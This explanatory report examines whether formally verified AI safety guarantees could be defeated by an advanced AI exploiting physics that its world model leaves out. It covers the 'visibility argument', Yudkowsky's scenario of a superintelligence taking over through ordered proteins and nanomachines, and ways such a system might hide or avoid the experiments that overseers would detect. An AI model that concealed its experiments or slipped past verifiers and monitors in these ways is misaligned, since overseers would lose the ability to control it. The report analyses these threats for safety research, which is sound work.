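# Whether exploiting unmodeled physics requires experiments that a macroscale model would register

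## The verified world model, the physics it omits, and the question in dispute

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making advanced AI systems safe by mathematical proof. Most current safety work relies on testing, in which developers and outside testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and the developers fix any faults found. Testing cannot show that no faults remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach in which engineers would write a mathematical description of the world where the system acts, state in the same terms which outcomes are unacceptable, and release the system's outputs only when a computer-checked argument bounds the chance of those outcomes.

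Any world model must leave out most physical detail. Critics ask whether a very capable system could use the omitted detail to do harm even if every proof about the system were correct. One reply is that finding a way to do this would take experiments, which use energy, equipment and materials that even a coarse model includes. The opposing view is that the system could work out a way from existing data and succeed on its first attempt.

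### How the guarantee works

The scheme has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, in the model's variables. The verifier is a program that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification, or at least a sound numerical bound.

Suppose an AI system operates the heater on a sealed steel tank of gas. The world model has one physical variable, the pressure, and two rules: an hour with the heater on raises the pressure by at most 20 kilopascals, and an hour with the heater off does not raise it. The safety specification requires the pressure to stay below 300 kilopascals. The AI system's policy is to run the heater only in hours that begin with the pressure at 270 or less. The verifier can then prove that the policy is safe. An hour that begins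 at 270 or less ends at 290 or less, and the pressure does not rise in an hour that begins above 270, because the heater is off. A tank that starts at 200 therefore never passes 290.

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model *m* as a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a model *m*. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The physical world is not an input to this calculation. If someone lights a fire under the tank, the tank bursts even though the proof remains valid for the model, in which only the heater can warm the tank.

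Because of this dependence, Dalrymple and colleagues say the model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, conservatively overapproximate them. This means allowing for more outcomes than can really occur, so that mistakes fall on the side of caution. This is why their world model returns a set of distributions rather than one. They suggest treating people the same way. The model would list a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to confirm safety for all of them.

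They also show how doubt about the model should weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can have at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence in a policy proved safe over *n* steps. Over a thousand steps, that is 99 per cent if ε is one in 100,000, but 37 per cent if ε is one in 1,000. The formula needs a true upper limit on ε. An error rate measured in ordinary operation may not provide one, because a system that searches hard for effective plans can end up in the situations where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises against it.

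Checking the mathematics more carefully does not help with any of this, because a model can be internally consistent and still misdescribe its subject. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal world models, three times each, and compared the results with their own reference models. Of the 135 generated models, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checked among other things that they ran and that their probabilities summed to one, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model with the best coverage, reproduced on average 56 per cent of the reference structure. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because the score also falls when a generated model divides the same situation more finely or more coarsely.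 But these were small games with known rules, far easier to describe than a laboratory or a power grid.

### Sound abstraction

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At Level 2, a machine-learning system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed. At Level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. Level 5 uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. One AI system can mix levels, for example by modeling its own sensors more rigorously than the society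 around it.

A sound abstraction is a simplified description that never rules out anything the detailed system can do. In the tank, the detailed state is the position and velocity of every molecule, and the simplified state is the pressure. To find the pressure an hour from now, we can either let the molecules move for an hour according to the true laws and then read the gauge, or read the gauge now and apply the pressure rule. The abstraction is sound if, for every initial arrangement of molecules, the pressures the first method can produce are all among those the second allows. Taken literally, this includes rare arrangements in which most of the gas rushes at one wall, so a working engineer would probably settle for a bound on their probability.

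The gauges on a tank of nitrogen and a tank of mixed hydrogen and oxygen can both read 200 kilopascals, but a spark from the heater detonates only the mixture. The pressure rule is not sound for the second tank, because it excludes the jump in pressure that the detonation causes. Engineers could repair the model by adding a variable for the composition of the gas. They could also overapproximate by letting the pressure jump to a bursting value whenever the heater is on. That rule would be sound but nearly useless, since no policy that ever used the heater could pass. Overapproximation can protect against omitted physics, but it also rules out useful actions, and no policy would pass if the model allowed for every possible outcome.

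The dispute concerns macroscale models, whose variables are coarse quantities such as objects, energy use, materials and equipment. Designers have reason to use them because finer models need more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues name the immense computational complexity of Level 4 models as one of the main challenges. Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* that an earlier plan of Dalrymple's would save a great deal of computation by modelling the world at several scales and using the finer ones only where they matter. If a robot is conducting a chemistry experiment in a room, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, but otherwise it can generally ignore the microscopic level. The decision to ignore that level rests on a coarse judgement that nothing chemically interesting is happening in the room.

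Work on such guarantees has recently moved away from the physical settings where this difficulty is greatest. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had Dalrymple as its first director. It dropped a planned second phase on applications that combine software with physical processes, and turned its demonstrations towards cybersecurity, where the software still depends on the physics of the chips it runs on. The programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and written by its current director, Ammann, still lists energy, transport and medical devices among later targets, and describes planning tools whose recommendations would carry "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model".

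### Three kinds of unmodeled physics

Unmodeled physics is any physical behaviour that the world model does not represent, whether or not scientists know of it. It comes in three kinds, which differ in what an AI system would have to learn before it could use them.

One kind of omitted physics is an unknown fundamental law. Physicists have no confirmed theory of quantum gravity, so nobody can write one into a model or prove that an abstraction is sound with respect to it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider quantum gravity's effects irrelevant to contemporary AI systems, and would add a requirement that the system stay within conditions where present theories are accurate. The claim that physicists already know every law that matters in everyday life is itself contested.

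A modeller can also leave out the effect of a known law. A proof about a computer program normally assumes that a memory cell keeps the value last written to it. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip repeatedly until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attack relies on known electromagnetic effects between circuits that the proof treats as separate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, and they cite a review of Rowhammer.

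The last is the behaviour of a complex material or device that follows from known laws but that nobody has measured or computed. In *Radical Abundance*, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler gives the example of steel. Engineers find the tensile strength of a grade of steel by looking it up in a table or pulling a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from physical law. A new alloy's strength is a consequence of quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, but no table lists it, so it stays unknown until somebody tests a sample or finds a calculation good enough to replace the test.

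Some worry that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most alarming scenarios assume an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. That is a fair point about what can exist, but it does not show that the verifier will have such a model. The verifier's model also has to be adequate for every route, whereas an AI system exploiting a gap needs accurate knowledge of only one. Working with sets of models does not solve this problem either. As Kolly and Segerie acknowledge, it helps with uncertainties that people can name but cannot put a probability on. It does not help with facts that nobody has thought to consider.

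### The visibility argument and its premises

The visibility argument offers a way to live with an incomplete model. It accepts that the model omits physics and holds that nobody could exploit the omission without first doing something the model does include. It needs four premises:

1. The exploit depends on knowledge that is not yet available.
2. Gaining that knowledge takes physical trials.
3. The trials change coarse variables of the world model by more than their normal variation; in short, they register.
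4. The verifier, a run-time monitor or a human overseer recognises what the change means and acts before the exploit works.

This report reconstructs the four premises from shorter remarks, because no published source sets out the argument in this form. The closest remarks come from Kolly and Segerie, who write that the world model can do without advanced physics because an AI system that passed the check would be very cautious and unlikely to engage in risky physics experiments. They say the check would stop a system that risked interfering with experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, even though the model contained no unified theory of physics. The model therefore needs only "quantum chemistry and higher levels". In this version, the verifier rejects a plan in advance because it contains a dangerous experiment, so nobody has to detect anything afterwards. But the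 experiment must still be recognizable as one in the model's coarse terms, and Kolly and Segerie take for granted that the danger would come through an experiment.

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* defends the need for trials more fully. The essay is about whether an AI system could quickly produce self-replicating molecular machines. Its author grants that such a system could learn from much less data than people need, but says it would still need some. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because others have already studied each component in isolation. Nobody has studied the components of a new kind of nanomachine in that way, so the designer would need well-equipped laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports of how each prototype failed.

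Objections to the visibility argument are easiest to compare by the premise each one denies. Rowhammer is a counterexample to the premise that the exploit requires new knowledge. Its mechanism is published, so an AI system would only have to read about it and perhaps adjust the attack to the particular chip. When a modeller has left out a known effect, the visibility argument offers little protection, and the remedy is to add the effect to the model.

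According to the first-attempt argument, nobody yet has the necessary knowledge, but gaining it does not require trials, since a very capable system could infer it from existing measurements and established theory. This is the deepest of the four disagreements, because if such inference is possible, there may be no experiment to observe.

A different objection accepts that trials are necessary but denies that they would register. Whether a trial registers depends on its footprint, meaning the energy, materials, equipment, purchases, time and human help it uses. If a laboratory's electricity demand varies by five kilowatts from day to day, a fifty-watt trial is too small to distinguish from that variation. A program that experiments on the computer it already runs on may need no purchases or human help.

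Experiments can also register in the model and still pass for ordinary work. A laboratory that buys reagents and runs its instruments all night changes several coarse variables, but so does every other busy laboratory, and the overseers may see no reason to act. This objection denies the premise about recognition. The nanobot essay anticipates it, arguing that most of what the AI system needed to learn would be specific to nanomachines, so unrelated experiments would not supply it. That reply works when the cover is far from the real purpose, but it is weaker when the two are close, as in a legitimate laboratory for molecular engineering. The author also concedes that concealment could matter in the long run.

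The visibility argument fails if any one premise fails. Someone who gave each premise an independent 90 per cent chance of holding would have about 66 per cent confidence in the conclusion. That might be reassuring for one layer of defence among several, but it is much weaker than the bounds a safety guarantee is supposed to provide.

Most of the published debate is about nanotechnology, so its arguments apply only partly to exploits like Rowhammer. A self-replicating machine needs many untested parts to work together in an uncontrolled environment, whereas such an exploit needs only one physical channel, a process by which an action produces an effect. Rowhammer's channel runs between neighbouring rows of one chip. Good reasons to expect years of visible laboratory work before the first nanobot therefore do not, by themselves, justify expecting the same before an exploit of this kind.

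## The dispute over whether a superintelligence could succeed on its first attempt

The nanotechnology debate goes back to a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, that can reach the world only through the internet. It works out how to design proteins that would act as simple molecular machinery, orders them from existing companies, and uses the first crude machines to build better ones. He guessed that this might take about a week from the moment the system could predict how proteins fold. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that week as more than 19,000 years.

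In 2022 Yudkowsky repeated the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, as his "lower-bound model" of how such a system could defeat humanity, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might do better. He expects it to need few trials because a more capable mind should learn from less evidence than people do. Information theory limits how much anyone can learn from an observation, but he thinks the limit is very high.

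Yudkowsky and his critics agree that a long run of large failures would be visible, which the visibility argument requires. In the same essay, he argues that developers cannot make an AI system safe by letting it practise world-changing tasks. Nobody would get a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's AI chips, he writes, "because people will notice". The dispute is over whether a superintelligence would need such a run of failures.

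### The case that trials are necessary

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023). It discusses four ways of avoiding a long research programme. This report has already covered two of them, working from a blueprint and hiding the experiments inside other work, along with the author's answers.

The system might also simulate everything. The author agrees that known physics probably describes a working nanobot as precisely as anyone would need, but points out that nobody can run the fundamental equations for a large system. Physicists instead use simplified models, and they need experiments to justify the simplifications.

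Finally, the system might start from existing biology, since living cells already copy themselves. The author replies that the cells would also have to communicate and run software to be of much use to the AI system, which would take a great deal of research. This reply works for a system that is trying to replace human industry, but not for one that only needs to do damage. The author thinks there are much easier ways to kill people but expects an AI system to avoid them because they would leave it without electricity or new chips, a motive that a safety guarantee cannot rely on.

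In the discussion below the essay, one commenter argued that people depend on experiments largely because their reasoning is so error-prone. A mind that made few mistakes could combine many weak clues into strong evidence, check its theories against existing data, and design around whatever it could not predict. It would also need only one approach to work. The author answered that even 10,000 parallel attempts would fail if the necessary data did not exist. Physicists need accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies because they cannot learn this from noise in other measurements. Similarly, the designer of a new molecular machine would have to measure its particular molecules.

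The comparison with accelerators is only partly apt. Everyday measurements contain almost no trace of high-energy physics, whereas a new molecule consists of atoms and bonds that chemists have measured in many other molecules. Much of the dispute is about how far that knowledge applies to the new molecule.

The author suggests that governments could take advantage of the need to experiment by setting up a worldwide warning system to watch for experiments with the technologies that a hostile AI would probably need. This is close to the visibility argument, and the author concedes that the warning system offers no protection if the AI can succeed without experiments. The author also expects that the case for needing trials will weaken over several decades, as factories become easier to switch to new products, robots take over laboratory work, and other people's research removes some of the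 unknowns.

### Development times for new technologies

*Contra EY* (2022) approaches the question through history. Its author observes that famously quick projects usually improved on something that already existed. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but engineers by then had decades of experience with aircraft. Wholly new technologies took much longer:

| Technology | Interval | Years |
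|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Start of the Wright brothers' work to the first mass-produced aircraft | 27 |
| Submarine | First proof of concept to the first sinking of a warship | 63 |
| Nuclear weapon | Einstein's relativity paper to the atomic bomb | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis to mass production | 36 |
| LED | Experimental device to commercial lighting | At least 30 |
| Digital photography | Development to overtaking film on cost and quality | About 30 |

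The author concludes that an AI system would depend on human labour for at least 30 years. It could think faster and work around the clock, but during that time it would need people to carry out its physical research.

These figures are a poor guide to the time needed for a first success. Most of the intervals end at mass production or commercial maturity, but an exploit has to work only once. The Wright brothers had a working prototype after four years, and mass production of aircraft took another 23. The intervals also include years when few people were trying, as a commenter on the essay says of submarines, and years spent waiting for better materials.

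The dates also don't show how much of the time went on thinking and how much on testing. Suppose a project took people 30 years, including three years of physical trials that nobody could skip or shorten. A designer that thought 10,000 times faster would do the other 27 years' work in about a day and finish in just over three years. If the unavoidable trials had taken only three weeks, it would finish in just over three weeks. We therefore can't infer a minimum time for a faster thinker from past projects unless we know how long their unavoidable trials took.

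Some physical delays are better documented. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter who says that making computer chips from raw materials takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks, and that even highly automated factories need people to make physical adjustments before they can produce something new. Even if a superintelligence designed a faster production line, somebody would still have to build it.

The footprint of the trials matters more to the visibility argument than their duration, which only determines how long overseers have to act. Secrecy could give overseers more time by slowing the research. Another commenter expected an AI system with human cooperation to do research much faster than people do, but thought the need for secrecy might be a big constraint.

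### AlphaFold as an argument

Yudkowsky answered *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* by citing protein folding as a precedent. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered predicting the shape the hardest step in his scenario, and people told him that even a superintelligence could not do it. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could handle special cases, by choosing proteins that fold in an especially predictable way. Drexler (1981) had similarly argued that designing a protein to fold as intended is much easier than predicting how a natural one folds.

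AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system far short of superintelligence, learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general. Yudkowsky argues that the nanobot essay's reasoning, applied in 2008, would have ruled this out.

AlphaFold 2's achievement is not in doubt. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a blind competition in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. On 87 protein domains, which are compact sections of a protein, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

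This refutes one common objection. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers. Jumper and colleagues explain that simulating the physics had proved intractable even for proteins of moderate size. AlphaFold 2 instead learned statistical patterns from known structures and from evolution. *Starting at Go* (2023), a review of the field, describes one such pattern: amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so comparing related sequences indicates which parts lie close together. AlphaFold 2's ability to predict the result without simulating the folding weakens the nanobot essay's answer about simulation.

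But AlphaFold 2 needed a great deal of data. It learned from a public archive of protein structures determined in laboratories, which by 2021 covered about 100,000 distinct proteins. Each structure took months to years to determine, and even at three months apiece, the archive represents 25,000 years of work. Researchers had to produce enough of each protein, purify it, find suitable conditions for preparing a sample and collect good measurements. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) notes that a protein can prove intractable at any of these stages.

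The developers also improved accuracy considerably without any new laboratory work. They had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the structures determined in laboratories.

AlphaFold 2 is therefore good evidence that an AI system can skip trials when it has a large archive of closely related measurements, but much weaker evidence about machines for which no such archive exists. Where there is an archive, a macroscale model would register nothing, because other people did the experiments years earlier for their own reasons. The nanobot essay's author responds to the AlphaFold precedent that all proteins consist of the same few building blocks, which simplifies the problem, and that predicting a protein's shape does not explain what it does.

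The protein shapes that AlphaFold predicted still had to be checked by experiment. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 predictions with X-ray measurements. They estimate that, in regions predicted with moderate to high confidence, between 7 and 20 per cent of side chains (the groups of atoms that project from the backbone) were wrong for the molecule in the crystal. The corresponding figures for pairs of laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystal forms were 2 and 6 per cent. In the regions predicted with the highest confidence, a tenth of backbone positions were still off by more than 2 ångströms. The predictions also did not account for the protein's surroundings or for small molecules bound to it.

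Later systems have filled some of these gaps. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, both from 2024, predict how proteins combine with small molecules and DNA. They learned largely from the same archive, which also contains such combinations. Other systems design new proteins. BoltzGen generates proteins that bind to any chosen biological target, according to MIT News' *MIT scientists debut a generative AI model that could create molecules*.

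Progress has been slower where measurements are scarce. Models of how proteins move and interact with drugs may need significantly more data, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026). In *How artificial intelligence is reengineering protein engineering*, Listgarten and Jiang (2026) describe protein engineering as a field that combines computation with many laboratory experiments, and in which AI makes the search for useful proteins more efficient.

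Yudkowsky's point about special cases still holds. A designer can avoid proteins that are hard to predict, so AlphaFold's failures on some natural proteins do not show that it would fail on carefully chosen ones. But the designer would have to find predictable proteins that also perform the required functions.

Drexler first proposed the route from proteins to molecular machinery. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), he writes that AI has removed the long-standing obstacle of protein design, but that the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several further generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck, which favours a system that thinks quickly. But if each generation supplies the tools for making the next, someone has to build and operate each one, which in effect tests its design physically.

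### Ways of saving experiments

Yudkowsky has more recently accepted that some testing would be necessary. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares describe such engineering as "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and expect the testing phase to be fairly short. They say that a first idea for a very novel, complex design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere", but that only one of many approaches has to succeed.

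Another part of the supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, lists six ways in which better thinking could save experiments. They differ in what they leave for an observer to see:

| Method | Physical trials that remain | Consequence for the visibility argument |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in earlier observations | None | There is no experiment to register |
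| Find an equally reliable but faster test | As many, but shorter | Overseers have less time to act |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel | More, all at once | Less time, but perhaps a larger footprint |
| Combine several tests and disentangle the results | Fewer, but more complicated | The footprint probably shrinks |
| Build a device that runs experiments faster | As many or more, inside the device | Less human help, once the device exists |
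| Build something that works under each of the ten best guesses | None before use | There is no experiment to register, if one of the guesses is right |

Only two of the six methods, reinterpreting old observations and designing for every plausible guess, are inconsistent with the premise that gaining the knowledge takes physical trials. The other four still require trials but change their size or speed. Some could make the trials easier to detect. For example, running a hundred of the earlier fifty-watt trials at once would draw 5 kilowatts, as much as the laboratory's power demand varies from day to day.

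Yudkowsky and Soares say the Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, after using better methods to map most of the genome in its last two years. That is an example of faster experiments, but the project was still highly visible. Their comparison with space probes is more relevant. Because launches are so expensive, engineers put far more thought into a probe than programmers put into software they can fix later. But engineers also test a probe's components extensively on the ground, so they forgo only trials of the whole mission.

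Their main example of learning from old data is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say eight years passed before astronomers tested the theory on new data by measuring the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. But Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. The eight years are counted from his 1911 prediction, which gave only half the correct amount of bending.

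Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. A careful physicist therefore had strong evidence for the theory before the 1919 eclipse, without any new experiment.

The example is most informative about unknown fundamental laws. General relativity has very few adjustable parameters, so one precise measurement could test it severely, and astronomers had already made that measurement. But the behaviour of a new alloy or molecular machine depends on many details that existing measurements may not reveal. Yudkowsky has gone much further elsewhere, suggesting that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis. Mercury's orbit lends little support to that claim, because the discrepancy took long and precise observation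 to detect.

Their other example is a design that works whichever theory is true. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. In the better-known account, the satellite was NTS-2, launched in 1977 as a forerunner of the operational GPS satellites. Its engineers ran the clock without a relativistic correction for about 20 days, measured how fast it gained time, and then switched the correction on. On this account, the design let the engineers do the experiment in orbit but did not make it unnecessary.

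The engineers also had only one main question to hedge against. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a device built for the ten most likely would cover fewer than one in a hundred of them. Those ten might still account for most of the probability if the designer already had good evidence on each question. Safety margins can also make some of the answers irrelevant. The method works best when existing knowledge has narrowed the possibilities, so it depends on old data almost as much as reinterpretation does.

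### What is possible and what is tractable

*Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?* (2023) separates two questions that are often mixed together in this debate: whether the laws of physics permit something, and how much time, data, equipment and experimentation even a superintelligence would need to achieve it. Living cells show that self-replicating molecular machines are possible, and Drexler's calculations suggest that much stronger ones are too, but neither shows how many trials it would take to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that physical possibility does not show that an early superintelligence could build such machines. A commenter on the 2023 post cites Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century but could not get parts made precisely enough to complete it.

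The post's author expects most important technologies to be both possible and tractable for a superintelligence, but admits that this intuition is hard to support with rigorous arguments about particular cases. The author also notes that a pessimist can answer even a convincing argument that one technology is out of reach by saying the AI system will do something nobody thought of. That answer is almost impossible to test as a prediction, but it is a fair objection to a safety guarantee, which has to cover plans that nobody has thought of.

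Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) that hardly anyone has tried to estimate how tractable specific technologies are. It proposes that researchers define a technology concretely, state their assumptions about the number, speed and physical equipment of the AI workers, and then estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks.

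Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky to show that such work can succeed. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, he calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful cases. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also gave no indication of how many engines would fail during development.

Estimates of this kind could more easily support the claim that a superintelligence could build a technology than refute it. If a billion AI systems as capable as the best human experts could build the technology within a few years, smarter systems presumably could too. If those systems could not, smarter ones might still find a way. The visibility argument therefore needs an estimate of the fewest trials with which a superintelligence could develop a particular exploit, and of the smallest footprint those trials could have.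 None of the essays in this exchange gives such a figure, even for the nanobots they discuss.

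## How much existing data can reveal about physics nobody has measured

The number of trials a superintelligence would need depends partly on how much it could learn from existing measurements. In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that it could learn a great deal. In the story, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim in a sequence that reaches Earth at one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which form a picture of a universe with different physics. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. Humanity, whose average IQ is 140, works out much of that physics from the first few, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

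Yudkowsky's story is meant to show that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. In it, he also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame that showed a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky argues that physical laws take far fewer bits to write down than a video contains. He relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of inference that considers every hypothesis a computer could express. A hypothesis that takes L bits to write down starts with a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴸ, so short laws start with much more weight than long ones. On average, each additional bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. If general relativity takes 1,000 bytes to write as a program, about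 8,000 bits of data could single it out in the best case, and a few video frames contain millions of bits.

Yudkowsky qualifies this limit by noting that a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version would, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to the limit. The size of a video file therefore caps the total anyone could learn from it, and the file could reveal far less than that about gravity.

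New data also matter greatly in the story. After the first picture, two theories remain despite years of work by the best minds on Earth. The first 128 bits of the second picture count decisively against one of them, and the other needs major revision after the third picture.

### What a webcam could show about gravity

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal asks what the pixels of a video could show. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. The essay says they would take five days to collide in empty space, but it makes a mistake in dividing by the mass, and the correct answer is a little over a day. Even so, each apple would move only about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds of video.

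A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard as the gravity of a nearby apple pulls on it. Longer footage of the two apples would not necessarily average out the wind, because apples side by side change the airflow between them, which may consistently push them together. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

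The footage would show that apples accelerate downwards, but many theories predict that. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the system would have to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view. The spaceship theory helps Yudkowsky's case a little, because Einstein started towards general relativity from the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same. The system would have that clue if it noticed two different apples falling at the same rate.

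The essay uses a picture of an apple and a picture of grass to illustrate the problem. At the end, titotal reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's law of gravitation.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that the law of gravity is a small part of what the system would have to infer. To get from an equation to an image, it must also work out that there is a camera on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples. Describing all this takes far more bits than the law does. A reasoner that penalised every bit equally might prefer a more complicated law if it came with a simpler account of the camera.

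Another commenter guessed that about a megabyte would cover these details, which a few frames could supply in principle. But that guess counts raw bits, and titotal observes that each extra frame soon adds little information. Once twenty frames have shown that an apple falls with constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Higher resolution doesn't help either if the image captures nothing relevant, as in a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on.

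### Raising a hypothesis and confirming it

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Titotal reads the story as implying that a superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent one after one frame of an apple and one of grass. As worded, Yudkowsky's claim is only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity. This is much weaker, because a system that listed every short theory would have general relativity on its list before it saw an apple.

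To confirm a theory, the system needs data that are more probable under that theory than under its rivals. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each theory. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, and so starts at odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against. Footage that both theories predict equally well leaves those odds unchanged.

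Newtonian gravity and general relativity make very nearly the same predictions for a falling apple. According to general relativity, light that climbs a height h near the Earth's surface loses a fraction gh/c² of its frequency, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For one metre, this is 9.8 ÷ (3 × 10⁸)², or about 1 part in 10¹⁶. Relativistic corrections to the motion of an apple that falls one metre are of similar size.

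Suppose a webcam video of one fall determines the acceleration to 1 part in 1,000, and that the errors in different falls are independent. Averaging reduces the error in proportion to the square root of the number of falls, so reaching 1 part in 10¹⁶ would take (10¹³)², or 10²⁶, falls. At one per second, that is about 200 million times the age of the universe. The best atomic clocks can detect a frequency shift of 1 part in 10¹⁶ directly, so the webcam is the limit here, not the intelligence of whoever analyzes the footage.

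To exploit unmodeled physics, the system must either be confident that a candidate hypothesis is true or have a design that works even if the hypothesis is false. If the system acts on a guess and fails, it has run a trial, and the visibility argument again depends on whether the macroscale model would register that trial.

### What coarse measurements lose

Falling apples are an extreme case, but statisticians have a general measure of how much data can reveal. Suppose a model has an adjustable number θ and gives each possible observation x the probability P(x|θ). The Fisher information in one observation is

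I(θ) = Σₓ P(x|θ) × [∂ log P(x|θ) / ∂θ]²

The Fisher information about a parameter θ is large when a small change in θ would noticeably change the probabilities of what we observe, and zero when it would not change them at all. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews a field that uses Fisher information to measure how easily data can distinguish one setting of a model from another.

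The Cramér–Rao bound uses Fisher information to set a limit on precision. If an estimate of θ from N independent observations is right on average, its standard error is at least 1/√(N × I(θ)). For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the information per toss is 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 4 for a fair coin. The standard error after ten thousand tosses of a fair coin is therefore at least 0.005. A more intelligent observer cannot improve on that from the tosses alone, although other knowledge, such as a careful measurement of the coin's shape, could help.

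Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, used Fisher information to find out what information is lost when a system is observed coarsely. One of their two main examples is a model of diffusion in which particles start at one point on a line and hop at random. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays put or moves one, two or three places to either side. Someone who observes the particles after a single step can measure all seven equally well.

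After many steps, the observer can still measure a few combinations of the parameters, but information about the others drains away. The calculation by Machta and colleagues implies the following changes when the observer waits 100 times as long, once many steps have already passed:

| What the observer wants to know | Fisher information after 100 times as many steps |
|---|---|
| Rate at which particles appear or vanish | 1,000 times as much |
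| Average drift | 10 times as much |
| Speed of spreading | One tenth |
| Lopsidedness of the hops | One thousandth |
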